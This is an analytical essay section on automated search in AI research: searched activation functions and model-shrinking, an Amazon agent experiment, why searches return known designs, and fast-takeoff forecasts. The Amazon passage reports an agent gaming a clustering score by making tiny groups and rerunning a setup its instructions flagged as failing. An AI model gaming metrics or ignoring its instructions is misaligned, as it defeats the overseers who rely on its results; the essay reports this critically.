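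SiLU owes its popularity to Google's automated search, which rediscovered it as Swish, the name Noam Shazeer used when he put it into a gated layer in 2020. In his results, Swish and the human-designed GELU performed almost equally well. In a feed-forward layer without a gate, the loss was 1.683 with Swish and 1.679 with GELU. With a gate, the losses were 1.636 and 1.633. Nearly all of the improvement came from the gate, which people invented. If nobody had searched for activation functions, language models would probably use GELU in their gated layers and work just as well, as Google's Gemma models do.

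Squared ReLU is a stronger example of a search result used in deployed models, and *Physics of Language Models* credits it to Primer, the project whose search found it. It is part of the standard model in the nanoGPT optimizer contest, which researchers also use as a test bed, as in *MuonGS* (2026). NVIDIA adopted it for Nemotron-4 340B in 2024 and for the Nemotron-H family in 2025. It has therefore reached models hundreds of times larger than those Primer tested, at a company with no stake in Primer. Most other developers have stayed with SwiGLU.

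### Shrinking a finished model

Search plays a larger part in making an existing model run faster. *Puzzle* (Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues, 2024) searched only among reduced versions of Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. For each layer, it allowed six versions of attention and nine of the feed-forward network. Each version was the original, a slimmer copy, a single linear map or nothing at all. That makes 54 combinations per layer and about 10¹³⁸ possible models.

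Nobody can train even a tiny fraction of these, so the NVIDIA team trained the pieces instead. Each replacement learned to imitate the block it would replace, using the original model's data at that point in the network. By training attention and feed-forward versions separately, the team needed at most (6 + 9) × 80 = 1,200 pieces instead of 54 × 80 = 4,320. It then scored each piece and solved an optimisation problem, which in simplified form is

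$$\max_z \sum_{i,j} q_{ij}z_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i,j} c_{ij}z_{ij}\le C,\qquad \sum_j z_{ij}=1$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is 1 if layer $i$ uses option $j$ and 0 otherwise, $q_{ij}$ is that option's quality, $c_{ij}$ is the time or memory it uses, and $C$ is the limit on the total. Adding up the quality scores ignores how one layer's errors can affect the next, so the team finished by training the whole assembled model to imitate the original. The entire process used fewer than 50 billion tokens, compared with the 15 trillion used to train Llama.

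The resulting Nemotron-51B fits on a single H100, NVIDIA's data-centre chip of the time. It has 2.17 times the original's throughput (tokens processed per second) and keeps 98.4% of its benchmark accuracy. NVIDIA released the model, and the technique is still in use. *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (2026) applies it to OpenAI's open-weight models. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes a related search that cut a model from 120 to 74 billion parameters so it would run in 24 gigabytes of memory. That leaves about 2.6 bits per parameter, before counting the memory the model needs while running.

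The gain is useful, but people have achieved similar gains by hand. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's combination of Mamba, attention and a new kind of mixture of experts has up to 2.2 times the throughput of GPT-OSS-120B. The two figures have different baselines, so they show only that the gains are similar in size.

### Jet-Nemotron

Gu, Hu and colleagues (2025), also from NVIDIA, reported in *Jet-Nemotron* that their 2-billion-parameter model generates text 53.6 times as fast as Qwen3-1.7B at a context of 256,000 tokens. They began with a trained Qwen2.5 model, froze its feed-forward layers and changed only its attention. An automated search first chose which layers should keep full attention, and it kept two. The team then compared existing linear-attention blocks and chose Gated DeltaNet. They designed an improved version, JetBlock, by hand, and used a small grid search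 to set its dimensions and number of heads.

Most of Jet-Nemotron's speed comes from linear attention, which humans devised. The size of the speedup also depends on the baseline. At 64,000 tokens, Jet-Nemotron is 47 times as fast as Qwen3-1.7B but only 12 times as fast as the Qwen2.5 model it came from. Those ratios closely match the ratios of KV cache sizes, which are 7,168 megabytes for Qwen3-1.7B, 1,792 for the Qwen2.5 model and 154 for Jet-Nemotron.

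What the search contributed was accuracy at a given speed, and here it did well.

| Attention block | MMLU (general knowledge) | Mathematics | Retrieval | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.6 | 32.3 | 69.3 | 58.7 |
| JetBlock | 56.3 | 32.8 | 69.9 | 58.5 |
| JetBlock after the grid search | 58.1 | 34.9 | 70.4 | 59.5 |

The new human-designed block gained 0.4 points on average, and ordinary tuning of its dimensions by grid search gained another 1.35, about three times as much. The gain from tuning was larger partly because the grid search found dimensions that allowed more parameters at the same speed.

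Such searches also now need little compute. *DASH* (2026) describes one that selects which layers of a 3-billion-parameter model should keep full attention, in minutes on a single GPU. Like DARTS, it adjusts the choice by gradient descent. The models it produced retrieved information from long texts better than the released Jet-Nemotron models and were competitive on general benchmarks.

### Models for phones

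Liquid AI used search from the start to design its LFM2 models. The candidates could use nearly every kind of efficient layer published at the time, including linear attention and Mamba. Liquid AI compiled each candidate for a Samsung phone and an AMD laptop processor, measured its speed and memory use on both, and discarded any that were too slow or used too much memory. The remaining designs had to do well on more than 50 quality tests after training.

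The search behind LFM2 kept returning simpler designs than the ones people favoured. Most of the model's layers are short gated convolutions, each covering three neighbouring tokens, and a minority use grouped-query attention. Adding linear attention or Mamba-style layers didn't improve quality within the same budget and usually made the model slower. LFM2 recombines known blocks, but the finding that the more elaborate ones were unnecessary on a phone is still informative.

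Liquid AI reports that its LFM2 models are up to twice as fast as rival models, but the difference varies by rival. On a Galaxy S25, the 1.2-billion-parameter LFM2 processes a 1,000-token prompt at 335 tokens per second, compared with 229 for Llama 3.2 1B and 377 for Gemma 3 1B. It generates text 28% faster than Llama and 3% faster than Gemma.

*Nemotron-Flash* (2025) reports another search for small language models, whose result beat all the 500-million-parameter baselines by more than 1.2 points on common-sense questions.

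Vision models for phones have relied on this kind of search for longer. After MnasNet, Andrew Howard and colleagues at Google built MobileNetV3 in 2019 by combining a search for models that run fast on phones with manual changes, including an approximation of Swish that takes less computation. The larger version of MobileNetV3 was 3.2 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet than MobileNetV2 and took 20% less time to run. Google also used search to design a related model for the AI chip in its Pixel 4 phone.

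### Twelve weeks at Amazon

Companies have also begun to run language-model agents on their own products, as Google did with AlphaEvolve. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually frank account by the team behind Amazon's book recommendations. The team applied Karpathy's loop to two systems, running more than 220 experiments over twelve weeks.

The first system turns each book into a list of 128 numbers so that books people buy together are close to each other. Its score, Recall@6, is how often a customer's next purchase is among the six nearest books. It had taken engineers four weeks of work to reach 3.79%.

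| Set-up | Best Recall@6 | Relative to the engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent changes settings and architecture only | 3.73% | 0.98× |
| Agent rewrites the whole training program | 4.17% | 1.10× |
| A second agent repairs the code before each run | 5.48% | 1.45× |
| A third agent suggests a new direction when progress stalls | 6.90% | 1.82× |

The last figure is from the most favourable of 11 evaluation dates. The average across all 11 was 6.18%, or 1.63 times the engineers' score. The rows are also in chronological order, so some of the later gains may come from extra attempts rather than extra agents.

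The agent also fixed a problem that nobody had given it. Only 17% of the catalogue had purchase data, and the engineers' system left out the other books. During an unrelated experiment, the agent proposed placing those books by their text alone, and coverage rose 5.8-fold. This is a standard remedy for missing purchase data, so the result is interesting mainly because the agent proposed it unprompted.

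The second system sorts books into nested groups and scores them by how similar the books in each group are. The agent raised this score from 0.348 to 0.691 by itself, and to 0.735 when people changed its direction between runs. But the agent had also learned that more and smaller groups raise the score, even when the deepest groups hold a single book. Chandran and colleagues had to add limits and further criteria, and none of the 15 runs met all three usability criteria.

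Each run of the first system took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs and cost hundreds of dollars, so its 60-odd runs probably cost tens of thousands of dollars. About 18% of them failed for technical reasons. In the second system, where a run cost a few dollars at most, the agent tested training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) at least six times, although its instructions listed this as a known failure. The team estimates that the agents saved eight weeks of engineering work. This estimate is doubtful because it counts the agents' own failed and repeated runs as work saved for engineers.

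Chandran and colleagues conclude that an agent optimises well within one approach but needs outside direction to leave it. In the first system, however, that direction came from another language model. It instructed the agent to stop adjusting the model it was optimising and give that model better information about which books people buy together, and the score rose from 5.48% to 5.98% in three runs.

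All these gains are offline, and a trial with real customers was still under way when the paper came out. That trial matters because *MLE Agents* (2026) describes a similar loop whose offline gains didn't reliably carry over to live use. However, *RecEvolve* (2026) reports candidates that improved an already mature recommendation model in live traffic.

### What adoption can miss

The inventory covers only what developers disclose. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the architectures of their leading models, so any of those models could contain a component found by automated search without outsiders knowing.

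Adoption also lags discovery, but that doesn't explain why Lion is absent. Muon came out a year after Lion and was used to train some of the largest open-weight models within two years. Lion needs no more memory than Muon and is just as easy to install, yet none of the models in the table is reported to have used it.

People may also pass over good designs for reasons unrelated to quality. Gu and colleagues dropped one linear-attention block, RWKV7, because it trained slowly, before they had compared its accuracy. They suspected that the slowness came from poorly optimised software. An unfamiliar design from a search would face the same obstacle, while one resembling Llama can use existing software.

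Adoption also doesn't prove that a component helps. Türkoğlu sampled 40 technical reports and found 73 claims of a new architectural or training idea. Only 19 came with a controlled comparison, and 34 came with no comparison. Two language models classified the claims and a third settled 33 of them, so these counts are approximate.

The table also doesn't show how many attempts were made. People have proposed thousands of changes to neural networks, most of which disappeared, while only a few dozen serious searches have looked for general-purpose components. One clear success and one shared success might be a respectable rate for so few searches, but nobody has counted the failures of either approach.

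## Why searches tend to return variants of known designs

Automated search has mostly found tunings or recombinations of known designs, and there are four plausible explanations. The search space may contain little else. Small tests may screen out ideas that work well only at scale. Selection by score may remove ideas that perform badly at first. Existing chips and software may give established designs an advantage. All four could be true at once, but they have different implications for whether the pattern will last.

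### What the search can express

A search can't return a design outside its space, and people usually build that space from parts they already know. When they do, the search can at best recombine those parts. This was clearly true of the cell-based architecture searches. It was also true of the uncertainty inequality, where a human change to the formula gained about 20 times as much as the search had.

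Letting a language model write any code removes the limit in principle, since the model could produce any program if it wrote enough of them. In practice, a search may be too small to produce an unlikely program. Suppose a model writes a certain new mechanism once in a million attempts. A search of 1,773 designs, the number ASI-Arch tried, has a 0.2% chance of producing it, while a search of a million has a 63% chance. *DEI* (2026) argues that each model favours certain kinds of program because of its training data, so sending every request to one model restricts the search.

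In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) measured these habits by having a language model change a small robot-control program 300 times in a row. They accepted every valid change, so no score influenced the result. They also reduced each program to a skeleton by ignoring details such as which way the robot turns. For example, "if there is a wall ahead, turn left, otherwise move forward" has the same skeleton as "if there is a hazard on the right, do nothing, otherwise turn right".

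Across 150 runs with 50 different prompts, the typical run visited only about 10 skeletons. An older method, which replaces a random part of the program with random code, visited about 143. Some runs ended up alternating between two programs.

One objection is that many of the prompts were requests for small changes. "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" led to an average of 1.7 skeletons, while a request for "exploratory modifications" led to 140, about as many as random mutation. *MadEvolve* (2026), which evolves algorithms for cosmology, likewise found that asking a model to "improve" code produced small refinements, and that asking for radical approaches led to new kinds of solution sooner.

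The choice of model mattered too. Claude Sonnet 4 produced only one skeleton in at least one run, whereas GPT-5 mini with reasoning switched on produced as many as 225. Gurkan and colleagues ran each model once per prompt, and their toy language has only three control structures, so the results are weak evidence about neural network code. They suggest that the tendency to reuse skeletons is strong by default and that better models and prompts can weaken it. But variety alone is of little use, because random mutation also produces plenty of it and most random programs are useless.

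### Ideas that pay off only at scale

Testing candidates on small models will miss good ideas if some designs gain more from extra compute than others, and the tests use less compute than the amount at which the ranking changes.

There is good evidence that gains can depend on scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained transformers and LSTMs with up to 29 million parameters. They fitted each family's loss, above the minimum that no model can beat, to a curve of the form

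$$L(C)=A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is the training compute, $A$ sets the height of the curve and $\alpha$ sets how fast it falls. The exponent was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, so the gap widens with compute. To reach a loss of 3.4 above the minimum, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach 2.5, it needed 29 times as much.

In an invented example, an old design has the LSTM's exponent and a new one has the transformer's, but the new one starts from a worse position. With compute measured in multiples of one small test run, the curves are

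$$L_{old}=3.0\,C^{-0.067},\qquad L_{new}=3.6\,C^{-0.093}$$

| Compute (small test = 1) | Old design | New design | Better design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.60 | Old |
| 100 | 2.20 | 2.35 | Old |
| 10,000 | 1.62 | 1.53 | New |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 1.00 | New |

The curves cross where

$$C=\left(\frac{3.6}{3.0}\right)^{1/(0.093-0.067)}\approx 1{,}100$$

At a million units, the old design would need 14 times as much compute to match the new one. A search that tests designs at one unit doesn't reveal this advantage, and neither does retesting the winners at 100 units, because the new design has already been eliminated. The series of larger tests in the search for Lion could reject programs that did well only at small scale, but it could not recover programs that would have done well only at large scale.

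The distances in the table are realistic. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so each of ASI-Arch's first-round tests used about 10¹⁷ operations. Gundlach and colleagues put the compute for notable models in 2023 at 1.3 × 10²² operations, roughly 100,000 times as much.

Rankings do sometimes reverse. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) compared ten architectures in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* and found that the best one can change with scale. In *On the Bias Against Inductive Biases* (2021), transformers did much worse than convolutional networks on small image problems, although they led among large networks of the same general type. A search that scored candidates on small photographs might therefore have rejected the transformer. Even a modest change in model size can reverse a ranking. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained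 Pretraining* (2026) reports that repeating the training data 36 times was better than 24 times for a model with 35 million parameters but worse for one with 80 million.

People make this mistake too. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind replaced it with one that uses more text. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small models in the original experiments. Gundlach estimates that the correction improved compute efficiency by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 levels of compute.

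However, the most famous scale-dependent gain, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, is also visible at small scale. Gundlach's fitted curves for the two architectures cross near 10¹³ operations, about a thousandth of the compute at which the fits begin. The transformer was ahead everywhere the team measured, so even a small search would have selected it. The team also found that undoing four later improvements to the transformer barely changed its scaling exponent, and that Adam and plain gradient descent scaled almost alike. Small tests would therefore have ranked most of these ideas correctly.

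The estimate of how much scale matters is uncertain too. Gundlach's group extrapolates to a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times by 2023, but changing the gap between the exponents by a quarter gives anything from 485 to 35,860 times. The group says some ideas might hurt small models and help large ones, but it has not found a new example. Searches that test designs on small models probably miss some good ones, but nobody knows how many.

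### Ideas that start out worse

A new approach may also perform worse at every scale than an old one that has already had years of refinement, until people have spent years refining the new one too. A search that keeps whatever scores best will discard the new approach, even if it could eventually have become better.

Researchers in evolutionary computation call a score deceptive when improving it leads away from the goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get free, you first have to push them together, which looks like a step backwards. They call such steps stepping stones, and a score based on distance from the goal often penalises them.

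They tested the idea with a simulated robot in a maze. An evolutionary algorithm designed the small neural network that steered the robot, starting with simple networks and gradually adding neurons and connections. In the ordinary version of the search, a robot's score depended on how close it finished to the exit. The maze had dead ends that ran towards the exit, so the robot had to move through low-scoring areas to get out.

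The alternative, novelty search, ignores the exit and rewards robots for finishing somewhere new. The novelty of a robot $x$ is its average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours among current and earlier robots:

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

Suppose $k$ is 3. A robot stuck in a crowded dead end has neighbours at distances of 1, 1 and 4, so its novelty is the average, 2. Another robot, in an empty corridor, has neighbours at 10, 12 and 14, so its novelty is 12. Novelty search copies the second robot, even though the ordinary score favours the first because it is closer to the exit.

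| Selection by | Easier maze, runs solved | Harder maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Chance | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the harder maze, scoring by closeness to the exit was no more useful than scoring at random. In the easier maze, it eventually worked but took about three times as many attempts as scoring by novelty.

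The same article contains the best objection to novelty search as a general remedy. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, robots could wander off into empty space, where every new position counted as novel. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and search guided by the ordinary score solved it in 2. The space of computer programs is also unbounded, and there are endless ways to write a different but useless optimizer, so a search for new designs needs some way to tell which differences matter.

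Program search methods already try to preserve diversity. *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026) notes that FunSearch keeps separate islands of programs and that AlphaEvolve adds MAP-Elites. If selection by score were the only problem, these safeguards should have solved more of it. But they may be too weak, since programs within each island are still selected for high scores, and in several early MadEvolve runs all the islands converged on nearly identical programs. Another approach is to split the score into parts. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) describes a method that scores a robot separately in different regions of a maze, without explicitly rewarding diversity.

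The maze example shows that deception can defeat a search, but not that the route to a successor to deep learning is deceptive. Nobody can know that route in advance. History gives some reason to think it could be deceptive, because neural networks trailed other methods for decades before overtaking them.

### Chips and software

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) attributes part of that delay to the machines available at the time. An idea wins the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits existing hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks depend on multiplying large matrices, which ordinary processors did slowly because they handled instructions one after another and fetched data through a narrow channel. Graphics processors, built for video games, could do many simple calculations at once. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor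 cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics processors.

Software had a similar influence. Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers mostly worked in LISP and Prolog, which suited logical rules but made neural networks awkward to write.

Today's hardware favours neural networks, especially those made of large matrix multiplications. Hooker's example of a design at a disadvantage is the capsule network, an image-recognition design meant to handle rotated objects better. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the chips used for deep learning. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips built for transformers could also hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, where a model refines a whole passage instead of writing one token at a time.

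Automated search can build a bias toward current hardware into the score. Karpathy's loop trains every candidate for five minutes, so a design that runs slowly on a graphics processor gets fewer training steps and a worse result. Searches for models that run on phones reject slow designs on purpose, which is sensible for a product but makes it harder to find designs that would need a different chip.

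Hooker concedes that the argument is hard to test, because nobody can rerun history with other hardware. Capsule networks might have failed even on chips that suited them. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also influence what manufacturers build, but adds Kuhn's observation that the dominant paradigm shapes new tools. AutoML-Zero is a partial counterexample to the hardware explanation, because it ran tiny programs on ordinary processors, where large matrix multiplications had little advantage, and still returned known ideas. The hardware lottery also can't explain why automated searches would do worse than human researchers, who use the same chips.

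### How people found new paradigms

Human breakthroughs also contain a lot of recombination. Like backpropagation, the convolutional networks that took over computer vision after 2011 had precursors. Kunihiko Fukushima published an early convolutional network in 1982, and Yann LeCun and colleagues trained one with backpropagation in 1989. The later networks combined these ideas with graphics processors and more layers, and this recombination changed how the whole field worked. ASI-Arch's estimate that 6.6% of its ideas were original therefore doesn't by itself rule out an important result.

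Companies and universities built special computers for AI throughout the 1980s and 1990s, and many failed. Some suited logic programs better than neural networks, and others were too expensive to improve. The maker of the Connection Machine, one of the best known, went bankrupt. Nobody knows how many algorithms failed in the same period.

Even successful human ideas are mostly small, so a typical sample of human work would look much like the output of a search. In Gundlach's experiments, most individual changes to language models reduced the compute needed by less than half, and most of the estimated gain by 2023 came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) attributes a much smaller share to the transformer, about 20% of the gains over nine years, but that is still nearly two years of progress from one architecture.

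The absence of a new paradigm after ten years is weak evidence in any case. Backpropagation is the clearest one in machine learning, and it became famous about 40 years ago. If the human field founds a paradigm once every 40 years on average, and at random times, the chance of none in a given decade is

$$e^{-10/40}\approx 78\%$$

An automated searcher as productive as the entire field would therefore probably have found none either. One a tenth as productive would have had about a 98% chance of finding none.

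New components are a fairer comparison because people produce them far more often, and here people are ahead of automated search. They also do much better per candidate, since the search for Lion generated at least 200,000 programs, surely more than all the optimizers people have published. But people have had the advantage of working on many more kinds of problem than the few dozen serious searches have.

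One real difference seems to be that a research community contains people who disagree about what is promising. In the early 1980s, Geoffrey Hinton and others argued from biology that neural networks needed massively parallel hardware, long before such hardware gave good results. A search with a single score has no such disagreement, and it usually discards losing candidates within hours.

### What stronger models and more compute would change

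| Explanation | Would stronger models remove it? | Would more compute remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Limited search space | Partly, if they explore more varied programs | Slowly, by allowing more attempts |
| Tests that are too small | Only if they can predict results at scale | Largely, if it goes into larger tests |
| Selection by score | Only if they can recognise promise in a poor result | No |
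| Existing chips and software | The software part | No |

More compute would help most clearly by allowing larger tests. The research organisation Forethought argues in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* that larger experiments make scale-dependent ideas easier to notice. At today's scale, even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM. But the larger the tests, the fewer can be run with the same compute. In the crossing-curves example, the compute for 1,773 small tests would be enough for only one test past the crossing point. If the largest models also keep growing, tests that look large today will be small in comparison.

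Stronger models can help most with the search space, although the evidence from Gurkan's toy language is thin. They could also help with software. AlphaEvolve has already written faster code for existing chips, and an agent could do the same for an unusual design that people would have abandoned as too slow.

Selection by score is harder to fix, because it requires deciding which low-scoring ideas deserve more time. A model with good judgment could do this, but the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested dropped their boldest ideas after small tests.

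Better models or more of the same chips would not help a design that needs different hardware. According to Hooker, a new generation of chips typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and manufacturers want a use that will last at least three years. An unproven idea would have just as much trouble meeting that condition whether it came from a machine or a person.

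## What the record implies for forecasts of fast takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, and a fast takeoff takes months or a few years. Most quantitative forecasts of takeoff speed extrapolate from how fast current methods have improved. The idea that AI will invent a successor to deep learning is partly an objection to those forecasts, because a trend fitted to one paradigm may not hold for the next.

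### The argument premise by premise

The objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems will automate AI research.
2. Automated research can find new paradigms.
3. A new paradigm could bring a large, sudden gain in capability.
4. So models that extrapolate present trends may understate the speed of takeoff.

Jack Clark's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives a probability of at least 60% that AI research will happen without human involvement by the end of 2028. In August 2026, people still selected the research goals and validated the results, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). The laboratories' own figures show agents taking over a growing share of well-defined tasks, so the automation premise looks plausible for at least part of the work.

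The track record is mainly evidence about whether automated research can find new paradigms. In machine learning, such research has produced tuning, recombination and a few candidates for new components. The record offers almost no evidence about how large or sudden the gain from a new paradigm would be, because no search has found one. That evidence has to come from human discoveries such as the transformer.

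### Would a smaller search find something almost as good?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, and the commenter Ofer debated a version of this argument around the start of 2020, in the comments on issue 80 of Shah's Alignment Newsletter. Ofer imagined a leading laboratory spending $1 billion on a single architecture search in a slightly unfamiliar search space. The search finds a complicated design that is generally intelligent once trained, although no earlier model had come close. Ofer thought this most plausible if nobody had run a search of that size before, or if the search took a very different path from earlier ones.

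Shah asked why anyone would go from a $1 million search to a $1 billion search without trying $10 million first. Ofer agreed that this was unlikely and was willing to suppose a $100 million search just before the $1 billion one, but didn't know whether its result would be almost as good. Shah thought it would be, because ten times the money buys at most ten times as many models, or models ten times as large. A design slightly worse than the winner is easier to find, so the $100 million search should already have found one.

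Shah's example treats the quality of each design as a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ designs is below $x$ only if all of them are, which has probability $x^n$, so the expected value of the best is

$$E[\max]=\int_0^1 (1-x^n)\,dx=\frac{n}{n+1}$$

With 100 designs this is 0.990, and with 1,000 it is 0.999. Ten times the budget buys less than one per cent.

The even spread does much of the work here, because it puts a ceiling on quality that a modest search almost reaches. Shah expected real distributions to have more bad designs, but thought that evolution and gradient descent could deal with them. The result changes if the top of the distribution has no ceiling. In a Pareto distribution, a standard model of quantities with rare, very large values, the chance that a design's quality exceeds $x$ is

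$$P(X>x)=x^{-\alpha}\qquad(x\ge 1)$$

and a smaller $\alpha$ makes extreme values more common. Among $n$ designs, about $n x^{-\alpha}$ exceed $x$. Setting this number to one gives the typical quality of the best design, $n^{1/\alpha}$.

| Distribution of quality | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 1.01 |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 4.6 | 10 | 2.2 |
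| Pareto, α = 2 | 10 | 32 | 3.2 |
| Pareto, α = 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |

With α = 1, the smaller search finds something only a tenth as good, rather than almost as good. But a heavy tail alone doesn't surprise forecasters, because each tenfold increase in budget multiplies the typical result by the same factor. Someone who plotted the results of the $1 million, $10 million and $100 million searches on logarithmic axes could roughly predict the next one. A surprise also requires luck. The chance that a large search finds something more than ten times as good as its typical result is about $1-e^{-10^{-\alpha}}$, which is 9.5% for α = 1 and 1% for α = 2.

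Which case applies depends on how quality is distributed among the best candidates in the search space. In the DARTS space, the best of 214 random architectures was only half a percentage point above the average, much as in Shah's example. Across everything people have tried in language modelling, the gains look more like a Pareto distribution, with many small improvements and one very large one, the transformer. A space broad enough to contain a successor to deep learning probably has a heavier tail than the DARTS space, which favours Ofer's case.

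Ofer also objected that real searches don't draw at random, and that generally intelligent designs might be as rare as one in 10¹⁰. Shah replied that designs almost as good would then be more common, perhaps one in 10⁹. On those figures, a search that draws a billion designs has a 63% chance of finding one that is almost as good and a 10% chance of finding a generally intelligent one, so it would usually find the weaker design first. Ofer answered that a search moving in small steps might reach the intelligent design by a path that smaller searches had missed.

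FunSearch's cap set fits both views. Only 4 of 140 runs found it, so the path the search took mattered, but the previous record was already 97% as large. One result in mathematics can't settle the question for general intelligence, and Shah's argument seems the better default when budgets grow in steps. Shah disputed only a sudden jump and did not dispute that AI would transform the world.

### What the absence of a new paradigm shows

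A decade without a new paradigm is weak evidence of a limit, since people have rarely founded one in a decade either. But automated research could soon pack far more work into each year, so effort is a better measure than time. If paradigms arrive at random, on average once per $N$ units of research effort, the chance that $m$ units produce none is

$$e^{-m/N}$$

Nobody knows either number, so these two cases are illustrative. Let one unit be a year of work by a capable researcher, and let $N$ be 100,000. If all automated searches so far amount to 5,000 such years, the chance of finding no paradigm is $e^{-0.05}$, or 95%. If they amount to 300,000, it is $e^{-3}$, or 5%.

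Suppose someone initially thinks it equally likely that automated searchers find paradigms at this rate and that they can't find them at all. Since the searchers have found none, the probability that they can't rises from 50% to 51% in the 5,000-year case and to 95% in the 300,000-year case.

The smaller figure is probably closer to the truth for searches up to 2024, because effort spent in a space that can't express a new paradigm should count as zero, however many processors it used. Searches with language models have far broader spaces, but their results are too recent to judge. If the forecasts of automation came true, the absence of a new paradigm would quickly become strong evidence of a limit. If AI systems did 50,000 researcher-years of effective work annually, the chance of six years without a new paradigm would be only 5% under the same assumptions.

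The same formula applies to new components. If a new component takes 2,500 researcher-years on average, 5,000 researcher-years should yield about two, with a 14% chance of none. On these invented figures, an ordinary searcher would have produced roughly as many as the handful of plausible candidates found so far, such as DiscoRL's learning rule. This gives some support to the view that automated searchers are limited mainly by effort and breadth, but it provides no direct evidence that they can start a new paradigm.

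### A software explosion made of ordinary improvements

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue for a fast takeoff that needs no new paradigm. They ask what happens once AI can do all AI research while the amount of hardware stays fixed. They use "software" to mean everything besides hardware that improves AI, including architectures, training methods, data and prompts. They say their analysis relies on business-as-usual improvements, not on any discontinuous jump.

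In their toy model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software. The same hardware can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles out. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months. These times add up to a finite total,

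$$\frac{2}{1-0.75}=8\text{ months}$$

by which point the model predicts infinite progress. Real progress would hit physical limits first.

Outside the toy model, the outcome depends on $r$, the number of times software doubles each time the cumulative research effort doubles. One doubling of software needs $2^{1/r}$ times as much effort as the last, but twice as many AI researchers are available to do it. Each doubling therefore takes

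$$2^{1/r-1}$$

times as long as the previous one. Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1.

| $r$ | Successive doubling times, in days, if the first takes a month |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 |

Even at $r=0.7$, where progress fizzles out, the first year brings about a thirtyfold improvement, which is one reason a fast takeoff might not require a self-sustaining explosion.

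Eth and Davidson estimate $r$ from the history of several fields. Their central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. They settle on roughly 1 to 4 for AI software today, then lower this to 0.5 to 2 because growing hardware contributed to past progress. This range allows for both a fizzle and an explosion, and they say that we can't be confident either way.

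A new paradigm appears in their argument only as a possible way around obstacles. If experiments or long training runs became the bottleneck, AI researchers might switch to methods that need fewer experiments, or even design systems explicitly without training them. The track record gives little reason to count on such a switch, but most of the argument does not depend on it.

### How far small gains compound

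The case for a takeoff built on tuning and recombination is that small gains multiply. By a common estimate, the efficiency of algorithms triples each year, which is equivalent to about 110 separate improvements of 1% (1.01¹¹⁰ ≈ 3). Twice as many in a year would increase efficiency ninefold. None of them needs to be original, and agents are already good at finding small improvements when they can measure them.

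The weak point is the assumption that the gains from separate improvements multiply. Gundlach and colleagues tested a group of changes that turn an early transformer into a modern one. According to Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms, the gains measured separately multiply to 3.5 times, but the changes together improved efficiency only 1.3 times. On a logarithmic scale, that is about a fifth of the expected gain. If 110 improvements of 1% overlapped as much, they would multiply efficiency by 1.26 a year instead of 3. Improvements to different parts of the process, such as pretraining and prompting, probably overlap less.

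Most of the measured progress also seems to come from a few large ideas whose benefits grow with compute. The Forethought notes report that efficiency improved by an estimated 21,400 times from 2017 to 2025 along the actual path of growing compute, but by only 155 times at a fixed 10¹⁸ operations. At fixed compute, efficiency doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and nearly all of that improvement came from replacing the LSTM with the transformer.

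This weakens the case for a software explosion without big ideas, because Eth and Davidson's estimates of $r$ come from a history that includes such ideas. If progress at fixed compute depended mostly on one design as important as the transformer, AI researchers restricted to smaller discoveries might do much worse than the history suggests. However, these figures concern only pretraining loss. According to Eth and Davidson, methods applied after pretraining can also bring large gains, with a single method often equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute in particular domains.

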